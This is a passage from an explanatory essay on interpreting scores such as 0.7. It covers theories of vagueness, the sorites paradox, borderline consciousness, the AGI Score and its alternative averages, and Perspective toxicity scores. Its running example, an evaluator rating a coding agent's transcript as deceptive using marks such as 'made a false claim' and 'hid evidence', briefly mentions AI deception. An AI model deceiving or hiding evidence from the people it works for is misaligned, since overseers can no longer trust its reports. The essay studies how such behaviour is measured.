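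If speakers decide to count the 300-minute agent as autonomous, they must also count the 380-minute agent as autonomous. "The 380-minute agent is not autonomous" then gets 0, so "the 300-minute agent is autonomous and the 380-minute agent is not" gets 0.5 × 0 = 0. If they instead count the 380-minute agent as autonomous and leave the 300-minute agent undecided, the borderline range runs from 100 to 380 minutes. The 300-minute agent is 200/280, or 0.71, of the way along that range, so "the 300-minute agent is not autonomous" gets 0.29. "The 380-minute agent is autonomous and the 300-minute agent is not" therefore gets 0.7 × 0.29 = 0.2, whereas Zadeh's rule gives 0.5. "Tall and not tall" always gets 0, because "not tall" gets 0 once a person is counted as tall.

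The drawback is that an evaluator can no longer combine two published degrees without knowing how the properties are related. Edgington also left open where verities come from and why they should behave like probabilities. Decock and Douven (2017) propose that verities come from how our concepts relate to each other, and argue that such verities could plausibly follow the rules of probability.

### Other accounts of the same 0.7

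Many philosophers reject degrees of truth. The table compares what a score of 0.7 would mean for the 380-minute agent under five accounts of vagueness, and what could still change the score after the evaluator has timed the agent.

| Account | What the 0.7 reports | What could still change it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | 70% credence that the true boundary is at 380 minutes or below | Better evidence about the boundary, though nobody can know exactly where it is |
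| Supervaluationism with a measure | 70% of the acceptable boundaries are at 380 minutes or below | A different choice of boundaries or weights |
| Zadeh's fuzzy sets | The agent belongs to the class of autonomous agents to degree 0.7 | Different end points or a different curve between them |
| Edgington's verities | "The agent is autonomous" is close to clear truth to degree 0.7 | A different standard for "autonomous" |
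| Threshold uncertainty | 70% probability that speakers are using a threshold of 380 minutes or below | Learning how these speakers use the word |

A series of agents, each slightly less capable than the one before, shows where the accounts disagree. Suppose the first of 601 agents can work without help for 600 minutes, the second for 599, and so on down to the last, which needs help immediately. The 600-minute agent is autonomous. One minute seems too small a difference to separate an autonomous agent from one that isn't, so the 599-minute agent is autonomous too. Repeating this reasoning 600 times leads to the conclusion that the agent that needs help immediately is autonomous.

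This is the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces it to Eubulides, around 400 BCE, who removed grains from a heap one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* explains that such a series must be ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies. Here the dimension is minutes of unaided work.

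### Epistemicism

Epistemicists hold that one of the 600 steps is false. Perhaps an agent that can work for 317 minutes is autonomous and one that can work for 316 is not. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright, 1995) criticizes this view, and describes its central claim as being that vague words draw completely sharp distinctions and vagueness is only our ignorance of where the lines are.

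Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of epistemicism, explains this ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose someone guesses correctly that the boundary is at 317. If people had used the word "autonomous" slightly differently, the boundary might have been at 318, and the same person would still have guessed 317, so the guess is too close to being wrong to count as knowledge.

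If epistemicism is true, the 380-minute agent either is autonomous or is not, so it cannot be autonomous to degree 0.7. The 0.7 must be a credence, which makes it a class probability. Epistemicism would also change the result of Laskey's clarity test, because a clairvoyant who knows every fact would know where "tall" begins and could say unambiguously whether her son will be tall.

It is hard to say what makes 317 the right number. No speaker chose it, and speakers who know exactly how long every agent can work still hesitate and disagree about where the boundary is. Epistemicists can reply that usage fixes the boundary in a way too complicated for anyone to work out, but accepting this means believing in a fact that nobody could ever check.

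### Supervaluationism

In Fine's theory, supervaluationism, speakers have not fully settled the meaning of a vague word, and there are many acceptable ways to complete it by drawing a sharp boundary. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "The blob is pink and red" is false because every acceptable boundary between pink and red puts the blob on only one side.

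In the series, "one minute never makes the difference" is false, because every acceptable boundary falls between two neighbouring agents. But different acceptable boundaries fall between different pairs, so there is no particular pair for which it is true that one agent is autonomous and the next is not. Many people find it odd that a boundary exists even though no particular place can truly be called the boundary.

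Under this theory, "the 380-minute agent is autonomous" is neither true nor false. To get a number such as 0.7, someone has to add a measure, meaning a rule for how much each boundary counts. If the acceptable boundaries are the 400 whole minutes from 101 to 500 and each counts equally, 280 of them are at 380 or below, so the share is 0.7.

*Degree supervaluational logic* (Williams, 2010) discusses whether such a measure exists. Counting works for a finite number of boundaries, but with infinitely many, it is contentious whether any one measure is right. Williams mentions weighting boundaries by how well they fit the facts that determine a word's meaning, but expects any such weighting to be controversial. The choice of measure changes the result even for the coding agent. If the evaluator spreads the boundaries evenly by ratio instead of by minutes, so that as many fall between 100 and 200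 minutes as between 200 and 400, the share at or below 380 minutes is 0.83.

Keefe, who defends supervaluationism, thinks these shares are of little use. She would decide whether to reason from a claim by asking whether it is true on every acceptable boundary, which does not require measuring the share of boundaries on which it is true.

Philosophers also disagree about what someone who knows all the facts should believe. Williams explores the view that their credence should match the degree, so an evaluator who accepts the measure should be 70% confident that the 380-minute agent is autonomous. He contrasts this with Hartry Field's view that anyone who thinks a claim is indeterminate should reject both the claim and its negation. On Field's view, an evaluator who is certain that the agent is a borderline case should not report a credence of 0.7.

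### Degree theories in the series

A degree theorist can say that truth decreases gradually along the series. With the straight line from 100 to 500 minutes, the degree drops by only 0.0025 at each step but falls from 1 to 0 over 400 steps.

Explaining why each step seems right is harder. Under Zadeh's rules, "the 300-minute agent is autonomous and the 299-minute agent is not" gets 0.5, and so does its denial, yet hardly anyone would call that denial half true. Other degree theorists use a separate rule for "if", under which a conditional falls short of 1 only by the drop in degree from its first part to its second. The step "if the 300-minute agent is autonomous, so is the 299-minute agent" then gets 0.9975.

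Every step is also nearly true on Edgington's account. The verity of "the 300-minute agent is autonomous and the 299-minute agent is not" is 0.5 − 0.4975 = 0.0025, so its denial has a verity of 0.9975. The conclusion of a valid argument can fall short of 1 by as much as the sum of its premises' shortfalls. Here, 400 shortfalls of 0.0025 add up to 1, so the conclusion can have a verity of 0. Edgington compares this with an author who believes every sentence in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake.

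Keefe objects that the paradox doesn't need hundreds of steps, because it also works with the single general claim that one minute never makes the difference. Edgington has to give this claim a verity of 0, although people find it as convincing as the separate steps. Most people have never considered the step from 237 to 236 minutes and would accept it because they accept the general claim. So being nearly true can't always explain why a claim seems true.

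Some other degree theories make the general claim nearly true by giving it the same degree of truth as its least true instance. A short argument from one true premise and one nearly true premise can then have a completely false conclusion. Keefe concludes that degrees are a poor guide to reasoning with vague claims, though she does not present this as a refutation of degree theories.

### Threshold uncertainty

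Lassiter, in *Vagueness, Interpretation, and Probabilistic Belief*, explains vagueness as uncertainty about language. He imagines perfectly precise languages that differ in where they set the cutoff for words such as "tall". Listeners can never be certain which one a speaker is using, so they assign each a probability. The probability that John counts as tall is the total probability of the languages in which he is tall.

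Every precise language has a sharp boundary, so the claim that one minute never matters is false in each of them and the paradox fails. Lassiter suggests instead that the probability of counting as autonomous never jumps from 0 to 1 between systems one minute apart.

On Lassiter's account, as in epistemicism, 0.7 is a probability, but the uncertainty is about what speakers mean, and evidence about them can reduce it. Suppose the evaluator is writing for a client whose contract defines an autonomous agent as one that can work for at least six hours. Six hours is 360 minutes, so the 0.7 becomes 1. An epistemicist would say that the contract gives the term a new meaning without helping to locate the boundary of the ordinary one.

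Sutton doubts that uncertainty about thresholds is enough, because accounts based on it arguably still draw boundaries. He prefers to model directly how strongly the use of a word like "tall" correlates with the heights of the people described. In his model, someone can know that a man is 180 cm and know what "tall" means, yet still doubt whether he is tall, because hearing "tall" may make that height no more likely than hearing "not tall" would.

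### Why 0.70 and not 0.71

"Clearly autonomous" seems to have borderline cases of its own. Even if speakers agree, as assumed earlier, that a 500-minute agent is clearly autonomous, it is hard to believe that a 499-minute agent isn't clearly autonomous. "Clearly clearly autonomous" may have borderline cases too. Vagueness about which cases are borderline is called higher-order vagueness.

All accounts that produce a precise degree have trouble saying where the borderline cases begin and end. The evaluator's straight line gives the 500-minute agent exactly 1 and the 499-minute agent 0.9975, so it replaces one sharp boundary with two, one at each end of the borderline range. Supervaluationists have to say which boundaries are acceptable, and Fine allows that "acceptable" may be vague too.

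Small changes to the end points change the score. With end points of 100 and 500 minutes, the 380-minute agent gets 0.70. With 110 and 490 it gets 0.71, and with 90 and 510 it gets 0.69. Anyone who insists on 0.70 therefore has to defend both end points to within about ten minutes, as well as the choice of a straight line.

Philosophers disagree about how seriously to take higher-order vagueness. In *Higher-Order Vagueness*, Bolton (2018) argues that the traditional definition of a vague word, as one with borderline cases and no knowable sharp boundaries, implies higher-order vagueness. He finds enough problems with this consequence to reject the definition. In *Vagueness, uncertainty and degrees of clarity*, Égré and Bonnay (2010) trace vagueness to the difficulty of telling very similar cases apart and propose that clarity comes in degrees.

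Dubois and colleagues have a simpler answer to the complaint that degrees are too precise, which is to treat the numbers as a convenient way to represent an ordering in a given context. On this view, an agent with a degree of 0.71 is more autonomous than one with 0.70, but the size of the gap has no meaning. Squaring all the degrees would change 0.70 to 0.49 and 0.71 to about 0.50 while preserving the order.

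If degrees only give a ranking, squaring them all loses no information, because their order stays the same. Squaring doesn't change which of two degrees is larger, but it can change how averages compare. Suppose one agent gets 0.9 for autonomy and 0.1 for reliability, and another gets 0.5 for both. Their averages are equal, but after squaring, the averages are 0.41 and 0.25. An evaluator who averages degrees is therefore relying on the distances between them, which the ranking alone doesn't justify.

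Lawry gives the example of a witness who tells a court that a suspect was short. Her statement would be clearly true for some heights and clearly false for others, but for heights in between it would be acceptable without being clearly true, and nobody would accuse her of perjury. To represent this borderline range, Lawry uses both the probability that the statement is clearly true and the probability that it is not clearly false. He defines the degree of truth as their midpoint. The midpoint alone doesn't show how wide the borderline range is, because a degree of 0.7 could come from 0.6 and 0.8 or from 0.4 and 1.

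### Can a system be 15% conscious?

Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness can have borderline cases. The Digital Consciousness Model avoids the issue by treating consciousness as either present or absent.

In a borderline case of consciousness, it would be neither clearly true nor clearly false that there was any experience at all. This is easily confused with faint or limited experience. A drowsy person may experience less than someone who is wide awake, but they are still definitely conscious, because there is something it is like to be them.

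Michael Antony argues against borderline cases of consciousness in *Are Our Concepts Conscious State and Conscious Creature Vague?* (2008). He sets out conditions for conceiving of a borderline case of anything, and argues that conscious states do not meet them. People can picture a head with just enough hair that they hesitate to call it bald. When they try to picture a state between having an experience and having none, they imagine either a very faint experience, which is already an experience, or nothing. In *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), Jonathan Simon also denies that there are borderline cases.

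Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Borderline Consciousness* (2023) that consciousness has borderline cases. Animals range from humans to very simple organisms with no obvious gap, and he sees four possibilities: only humans are conscious, everything is conscious, consciousness appears suddenly somewhere along the range, or some cases are borderline. He finds the last most plausible. Brains also develop gradually, so if consciousness appeared suddenly, some tiny physical change would take an organism from no experience to definite experience.

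He replies that the argument from imagination sets an unfair test. Anyone who succeeds in imagining what a state is like has imagined a definite experience, so attempts to imagine a borderline one would always fail, even if borderline experiences exist. This is a good reason not to treat the failure as decisive, but it doesn't show that there are borderline cases. Someone who finds a sharp boundary less strange than half-present experience can still accept that experience appears suddenly.

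The outcome of this dispute determines what "this system is 15% conscious" could mean. If Antony and Simon are right, the sentence is false as a statement of degree. Someone who says it may instead mean that they are 15% confident the system is conscious, or that the system's experience is much more limited than a human's. The second reading implies that the system is definitely conscious.

If Schwitzgebel is right, a system could be a borderline case of consciousness, but this does not justify a degree of 0.15. The coding agent's degree came from placing its minutes of unaided work on a line between two end points. Researchers do not agree on which dimension to use for consciousness. A theory that links consciousness to widely shared information suggests one scale, and a theory that links it to feedback loops suggests another. A system could be near the top of one and near the bottom of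 the other. Even with an agreed scale, an evaluator would have to decide which systems get 0 and which get 1.

A degree of 0.15 would mean that the system is closer to things that are clearly not conscious than to things that clearly are. It would not mean that the system has 15% as much experience as a human.

Credences and degrees can also be mixed. Suppose Anna is 15% confident that a system is definitely conscious and 85% confident that it is definitely not. Ben is certain that it is a borderline case, conscious to degree 0.15. Carla is 30% confident that it is conscious to degree 0.5 and 70% confident that it is not conscious, so the degree she expects is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. All three might write "15% conscious". If each is right about the possibilities and they later learn all the facts, Anna's figure will become 0 or 1, Ben's will stay at 0.15, and Carla's will become 0 or 0.5.

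## The share of listed properties a system has

The coding agent's 0.7 could also mean that the transcript shows seven of ten listed marks of deception. The list describes clear cases of deception, so it might include "made a false claim" and "hid evidence".

If some properties matter more than others, the evaluator can give each one a weight:

score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

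Each x is 1 if the property is present, 0 if absent, or in between if partly present. Each w is that property's weight. Suppose "the agent knew the truth" has a weight of 3 and the other nine properties have a weight of 1. A transcript with seven of the ten properties scores 9/12, or 0.75, if they include "the agent knew the truth", and 7/12, or 0.58, if they don't.

The total doesn't show which properties are present. With ten equally weighted properties, two transcripts that both score 0.7 may share only four.

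The Digital Consciousness Model also uses a list, but it treats the items as evidence about whether the system is conscious. A shared-properties score measures only the share of listed properties the system has, so it is final once the evaluator has checked every item.

### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that at least matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten broad abilities, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

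| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

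Each broad ability is itself a weighted list of narrower abilities. For on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 gets full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from feedback). Neither model gets any marks for long-term memory storage, which covers learning and retaining new things, such as remembering the plot of a story from the day before.

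The score is a plain sum, unlike indices that infer a latent ability from patterns of success and failure. Grading still takes judgement, because the framework describes tasks and doesn't fix a set of test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to produce their own estimates. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its 57% score doesn't apply to newer models.

### Why 57% is neither a chance nor a distance

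Under the paper's definition, an AGI needs all ten abilities, and the table gives GPT-5 a zero for one of them. Anyone who accepts the definition and the table should therefore put the probability that GPT-5 is an AGI at about 0, not 57%. Someone who doubts the grading might put it a little higher, but the 57% would not help them decide how much higher.

The points measure abilities, and one point may take far more effort than another, so the score doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work either. GPT-5 scores 30 points more than GPT-4, and 17 of those come from mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing. None come from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Projecting the 30-point gain forward assumes that the abilities that didn't improve will soon start improving as fast as mathematics did. But a single new method could also add most of the ten points for memory storage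 at once.

The list also covers abilities only up to the level of a proficient adult. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so further progress there would not change its score. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

Because the AGI Score is an average, ten points for mathematics can offset a score of zero for memory storage. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. He recalculates the scores using averages that penalise uneven abilities more heavily.

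The arithmetic mean, the usual average, adds the scores and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. The harmonic mean divides n by the sum of 1/score. For a system with two abilities that both start at 0.5, the table shows how high one must rise to keep each mean at 0.5 when the other gets worse. It also includes Fourati's results for GPT-5.

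| Average | If one falls to 0.4 | If one falls to 0.25 | GPT-5, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.75 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0.625 | 1 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.67 | No score is high enough | 0 |

With the arithmetic mean, a point gained on one score makes up for a point lost on any other. With the geometric mean, if one score halves, another has to double to keep the mean the same. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the lowest scores, so improving a strong ability soon adds little.

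All three belong to one family:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s values are the ability scores, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The arithmetic mean has p = 1, the harmonic mean has p = −1, and the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. Fourati's combined measure averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24 on this measure, and GPT-4 scores 7.

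Fourati attributes the 58 to Hendrycks and colleagues, but the ten scores in their table add up to 57. One extra point for working memory would bring the total to 58.

GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, which should make its geometric mean 0 because the scores are multiplied together. Fourati gets 16 instead by replacing zeros with a floor of 0.000001, which he says can stand for the smallest detectable competence. Recalculating from the 57% profile shows that the choice of floor largely determines the result.

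| Value used for memory storage | Geometric mean, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001% | 10 |
| 0.0001% | 15 |
| 1% | 39 |

Fourati's formula uses scores from 0 to 100, so a floor of 0.000001 means 0.000001% and gives 10. His figure of 16 fits a scale from 0 to 1, where the same floor means 0.0001%. No memory test could distinguish these two percentages, so the 16 is little evidence about GPT-5. The combined measure is less sensitive to the floor, and with a true zero it would be about 22 instead of 24.

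A true zero gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same geometric mean, 0, although GPT-5 is at least as good on every ability and much better on several. For this reason, Fourati considers the strictest averages too harsh and prefers the combined measure.

He also simulates a model that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30% instead of 0% on memory storage. On the 57% profile, this change raises the arithmetic mean by only three points, to 60%, but raises the geometric mean to 54%. Developers who want a higher geometric mean therefore have a strong reason to work on the weakest ability first.

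Fourati supports the combined measure by pointing out that GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10% on it. But this comparison depends on the choice of benchmark. In his own data, GPT-5.1, a later version, scores 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 94% on a mathematics competition. There is no particular reason to expect an average of ten abilities to match either figure.

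Which average is right depends partly on how well one ability can substitute for another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe developers making up for missing long-term memory by putting whole codebases into the text a model can read at once. They think this workaround is expensive and fails for tasks that build on days or weeks of experience. If so, an arithmetic mean may be reasonable for a one-hour task but misleading for a month-long project. They accept that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the ten separate scores with it.

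### Typicality and membership

Psychologists have studied how sharing properties relates to belonging to a class, mostly with everyday categories such as birds and fruit. In the 1970s, Rosch and Mervis noted that people can reliably rate something's typicality, meaning how well it fits their idea of a category. For most English speakers, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

Prototype theory explains these ratings by proposing that people represent a category by a prototype, a summary of the features its members usually have, rather than by a definition. *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories* (Hampton, 1998) describes similarity to a prototype in terms of the number and weight of shared features. A weighted checklist measures much the same thing.

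A penguin is a less typical bird than a robin, but it is just as much a bird. Hampton explains this with a threshold model, in which typicality and membership both depend on similarity. Typicality keeps rising as similarity rises. Membership stays at 0 until similarity reaches a lower limit, then rises along an S-shaped curve to 1 at an upper limit and stays there. Robins and penguins are both above the upper limit for birds.

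The same checklist score can therefore correspond to very different degrees of membership. On one of Hampton's curves, a transcript with seven of the ten marks has a membership of 0.875 if the borderline range for "deceptive" runs from 0.4 to 0.8, but 0.125 if the range runs from 0.6 to 1.

The evidence for the model comes partly from McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural Categories* (1978), in which 30 students judged whether items belonged to various categories and 24 others rated how typical the items were. Hampton plotted the membership judgments against the typicality ratings for 482 items in 17 categories, and an S-shaped curve fitted them well. Some exceptions were things whose appearance differs from their underlying nature. Appearance tended to affect typicality more, while underlying nature tended to affect membership more. Hampton used the share of people who said yes as his measure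 of membership, but he warns against simply equating that share with degree of membership.

Classes can also differ in how much similarity they require. The psychologist Lance Rips asked people to imagine objects halfway between two categories, such as a disc midway in size between the largest US quarter and the smallest pizza. Overall, 69% judged the object more similar to the category with the fixed size, like the quarter, but 63% put it in the more variable one, like the pizza. Rips took this as evidence that membership does not depend on similarity. Hampton replies that the two categories may have different thresholds, because something must be very similar to a typical quarter to count as a quarter, while pizzas can vary more. An evaluator who finds a good cut-off for "deceptive" therefore can't assume it will work for "dangerous".

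### Odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman raised a well-known objection to prototype theory in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983). They asked people to rate how well various examples represented classes with exact definitions, such as odd numbers. Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes*, reports that participants were as willing to rate odd numbers as they were to rate fruit. They rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, although all odd numbers are equally odd.

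The experiment shows that people will give graded ratings even when membership in a category has no degrees. So if a panel rates GPT-5 as a better example of an AGI than GPT-4, that doesn't show that either system is partly an AGI.

Hampton accepts that the ratings alone prove little. He thinks people asked to rank examples use whatever difference they can find, which for numbers may be familiarity or simplicity. He notes that John is a more typical name for a British man than Tyrone, but presumably not because it is more similar to other names.

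He argues that similarity has effects that familiarity can't explain. In one experiment he compared typical birds, such as doves, with atypical ones, such as ostriches. The two groups were equally familiar, and people named them equally often when listing birds. Typicality affected how quickly participants classified them, and the effect grew when the non-birds included near misses such as "bat". How often people name a bird had a separate effect, which the near misses did not change.

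Hampton also concedes that prototypes don't correctly explain words with explicit definitions. A typical grandmother may have white hair and bake cookies, but a woman with both traits is not a grandmother if she has no children. He maintains that most everyday words have no such definition, and that people weigh features even when a rule seems available. When he described an animal with zebra parents whose special diet made it look and behave like a horse, only a third of participants said it was really a zebra.

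This is a good defence of prototype theory for words like "fruit", but it doesn't answer the objection for words like "odd". Evaluators need to know which kind of word they are using. If "deceptive" requires an intention to mislead, a transcript with the other nine marks but no such intention is not deceptive at all. The evaluator should make intention a requirement, because the other marks could still outweigh it if it were only given a larger weight.

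### What a checklist needs

Psychiatrists use checklists to decide whether someone has a disorder. The fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (1994) allows some diagnoses when a person has had a given number of the listed symptoms for a given period. A checklist can support a claim that something belongs to a category in this way only if its items, weights and cut-off are justified.

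Each item on the list needs a reason to be there, and no two items should count the same thing. If "invented an identity" and "used a false name" are both on the list, one act of deception earns two marks. For the AGI Score, the justification for the items comes from human test results. People who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at the others, so leaving one off a human test may not change the results much. But GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, so its score depends heavily on what is on the list. Fourati's combined measure gives Gemini 3 Pro 67 on a list of 17 benchmarks, but that figure is not comparable with GPT-5's 24, because the 17 benchmarks don't test whether a model keeps what it learns.

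Some definitions of AGI don't use a list of human abilities. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied several kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. He found that evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on human mental abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and says others still need to test the method.

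Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to emphasise breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5 would score 51%. Without memory storage, it would score 63%. The weights within each ability also affect the score. GPT-5 gets 6 out of 10 for auditory processing, where speech recognition is worth four of the ten points. Fourati calculates that this would fall to about 3.3 if all five parts counted equally.

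The AGI Score's cut-off is 100%, so only a system with full marks for every ability can pass, whatever the weights or type of average. Those choices affect only how close other systems appear to be. With a cut-off of 90%, they could also affect which systems pass, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage. An evaluator could keep such a system from passing by also requiring a minimum score for each ability.

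The 100% cut-off may be too strict for the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a college degree. Some well-educated adults, who are the definition's standard, might therefore score below 100%.

Evaluators can choose a cut-off by testing it on cases they already know how to classify. For deception, they could score sessions in which experimenters had secretly told half of the agents to lie, and find the score that best separates the two groups. For AGI, the only clear examples of general intelligence are people. If GPT-4 clearly isn't AGI, any cut-off between its 27% and the lowest score of a well-educated adult would classify the known cases correctly. GPT-5's 57% may well fall inside that range, so evaluators can't use these cases to determine whether it counts as AGI.

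## The judgement people would be expected to give

If the coding agent's 0.7 is an expected judgement, the evaluator predicts that 70% of some population of readers would call the transcript deceptive. If the readers instead rated the transcript on a scale, such as 1 to 5, the evaluator would predict their average rating, such as 3.8.

An evaluator's prediction of people's judgement is incomplete unless she specifies the population, the question they would answer and the material they would see. Programmers who read the whole session may answer differently from users who see only the agent's last message. She can then check the score by asking a large random sample of the specified population.

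### The Perspective score

Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, has scored online comments for "toxicity" from 0 to 1 since 2017. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

Jigsaw's documentation gave the example of "You are an idiot", which might score 0.8 for toxicity, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. A user quoted this passage to Unitary, which makes similar classifiers, and asked whether its scores were also probabilities or measured how toxic the text was. The answer was that they were probabilities.

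Researchers have interpreted the Perspective score in several ways. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) follows the documentation and takes 0.8 to mean that around 80% of users would judge a post toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) also follows it, taking 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a test of how readily language models produce toxic text, instead treats the score as a class probability, the probability that a text is toxic. Conversation AI, the research project behind the service, described an early version as scoring text by its similarity to comments people had called toxic, which is closer to a degree of toxicity.

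The training data support Jigsaw's explanation. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between 3 and 10 raters judged each comment, and its label was the share who called it toxic. If six out of ten raters called a comment toxic, its label was 0.6. A program that predicted these labels perfectly would produce expected judgements.

However, Jigsaw then normalised the program's scores against a set of comments, half of which were toxic, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a comment gets 0.7 because 70% of similar comments in that set were toxic. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the comment is toxic at about 11%, assuming that toxic comments look much the same in both places. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the score does not correspond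 to agreement among raters, or to how severe or common toxicity is.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, compared the scores with human judgements of 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They took 50 tweets from each 0.05 step of the scale, so the average score was about 0.5. If the scores were expected judgements, a typical reader would have called about 500 of the tweets toxic. The five annotators each called between 12 and 103 of them toxic. They had special training and may have used the word more sparingly than Jigsaw's raters, but training alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

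The scores also changed over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that rescoring the texts in RealToxicityPrompts with a newer version of the service moved about 10,000 of them from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three years, so at least one version must have predicted it badly.

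Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will close Perspective after 31 December 2026. It stopped taking access requests in February. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still examine them after the closure.

### 70% of people, or people who are 70% sure

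Suppose two groups of 100 people read an agent's transcript. In the first group, 70 are certain that the agent is deceptive and 30 are certain that it is not. In the second, everyone is 70% sure that it is. The average credence is 0.7 in both groups. But if they have to answer yes or no, 70 people in the first group say yes and all 100 in the second say yes.

The agent's working notes might settle the second group's doubt, but they would not help the first group if its members disagree about what counts as deception.

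Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, measured judgement and confidence separately. They gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks. Participants answered on a slider from 0 to 100, then rated their confidence in that answer on a second slider.

In one question, participants rated how supportive it is to say "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art". The average rating was 69.4, with a standard deviation of 21.6. If 69.4% of participants had chosen 100 and the rest 0, the standard deviation would have been about 46. Most ratings were between 50 and 100, so the average comes mainly from people who found the remark moderately supportive and doesn't mean that 69% of people call it supportive.

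The evaluator may also be unsure how people would answer. If she thinks the share who would say yes is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, her expected judgement is 0.7, although she does not expect a 70–30 split. Reporting both possibilities would make her uncertainty clear.

### Whose judgement?

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest survey of how people judge toxic comments. Its 17,280 participants were people in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings.

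The researchers counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". The table shows how often comments with different Perspective scores met that threshold, calculated from the researchers' reported accuracy figures.

| Perspective score | Comments that counted as toxic |
|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 2% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 10% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 19% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 24% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 37% |
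| 0.9–1.0 | 51% |

If 85% of people found a comment toxic, at least three of five raters would say so about 97% of the time. Among the comments that Perspective scored between 0.8 and 0.9, at least three raters did so only 37% of the time. The result depends on the cut-off, since counting "slightly toxic" as toxic would raise every figure in the table. Still, Perspective was plainly wrong about some comments, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!", which it scored 0.83 and all five raters found not at all toxic.

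Kumar and colleagues also estimated how a person's background affects the odds that they call a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding their other traits constant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for people who considered it unimportant. Having been a target of toxic content multiplied the odds by 1.48, while having only witnessed it multiplied them by 0.78. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did liberals and conservatives.

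These ratios can change a score noticeably. Suppose 40% of people who are not LGBTQ+ would call a comment toxic, which is odds of 0.67. Multiplying by 1.64 gives odds of 1.09 for LGBTQ+ people, or 52%. The comment's expected judgement is 0.40 for the first population and 0.52 for the second.

People within the same group also differ. Kumar and colleagues looked for the Perspective score above which each participant would want comments removed. A separate cut-off for each person raised average accuracy from 0.37 to 0.68, while a separate cut-off for each age group raised it only to 0.44. The researchers seem to have chosen and tested each personal cut-off on the same 20 comments, which would exaggerate the gain.

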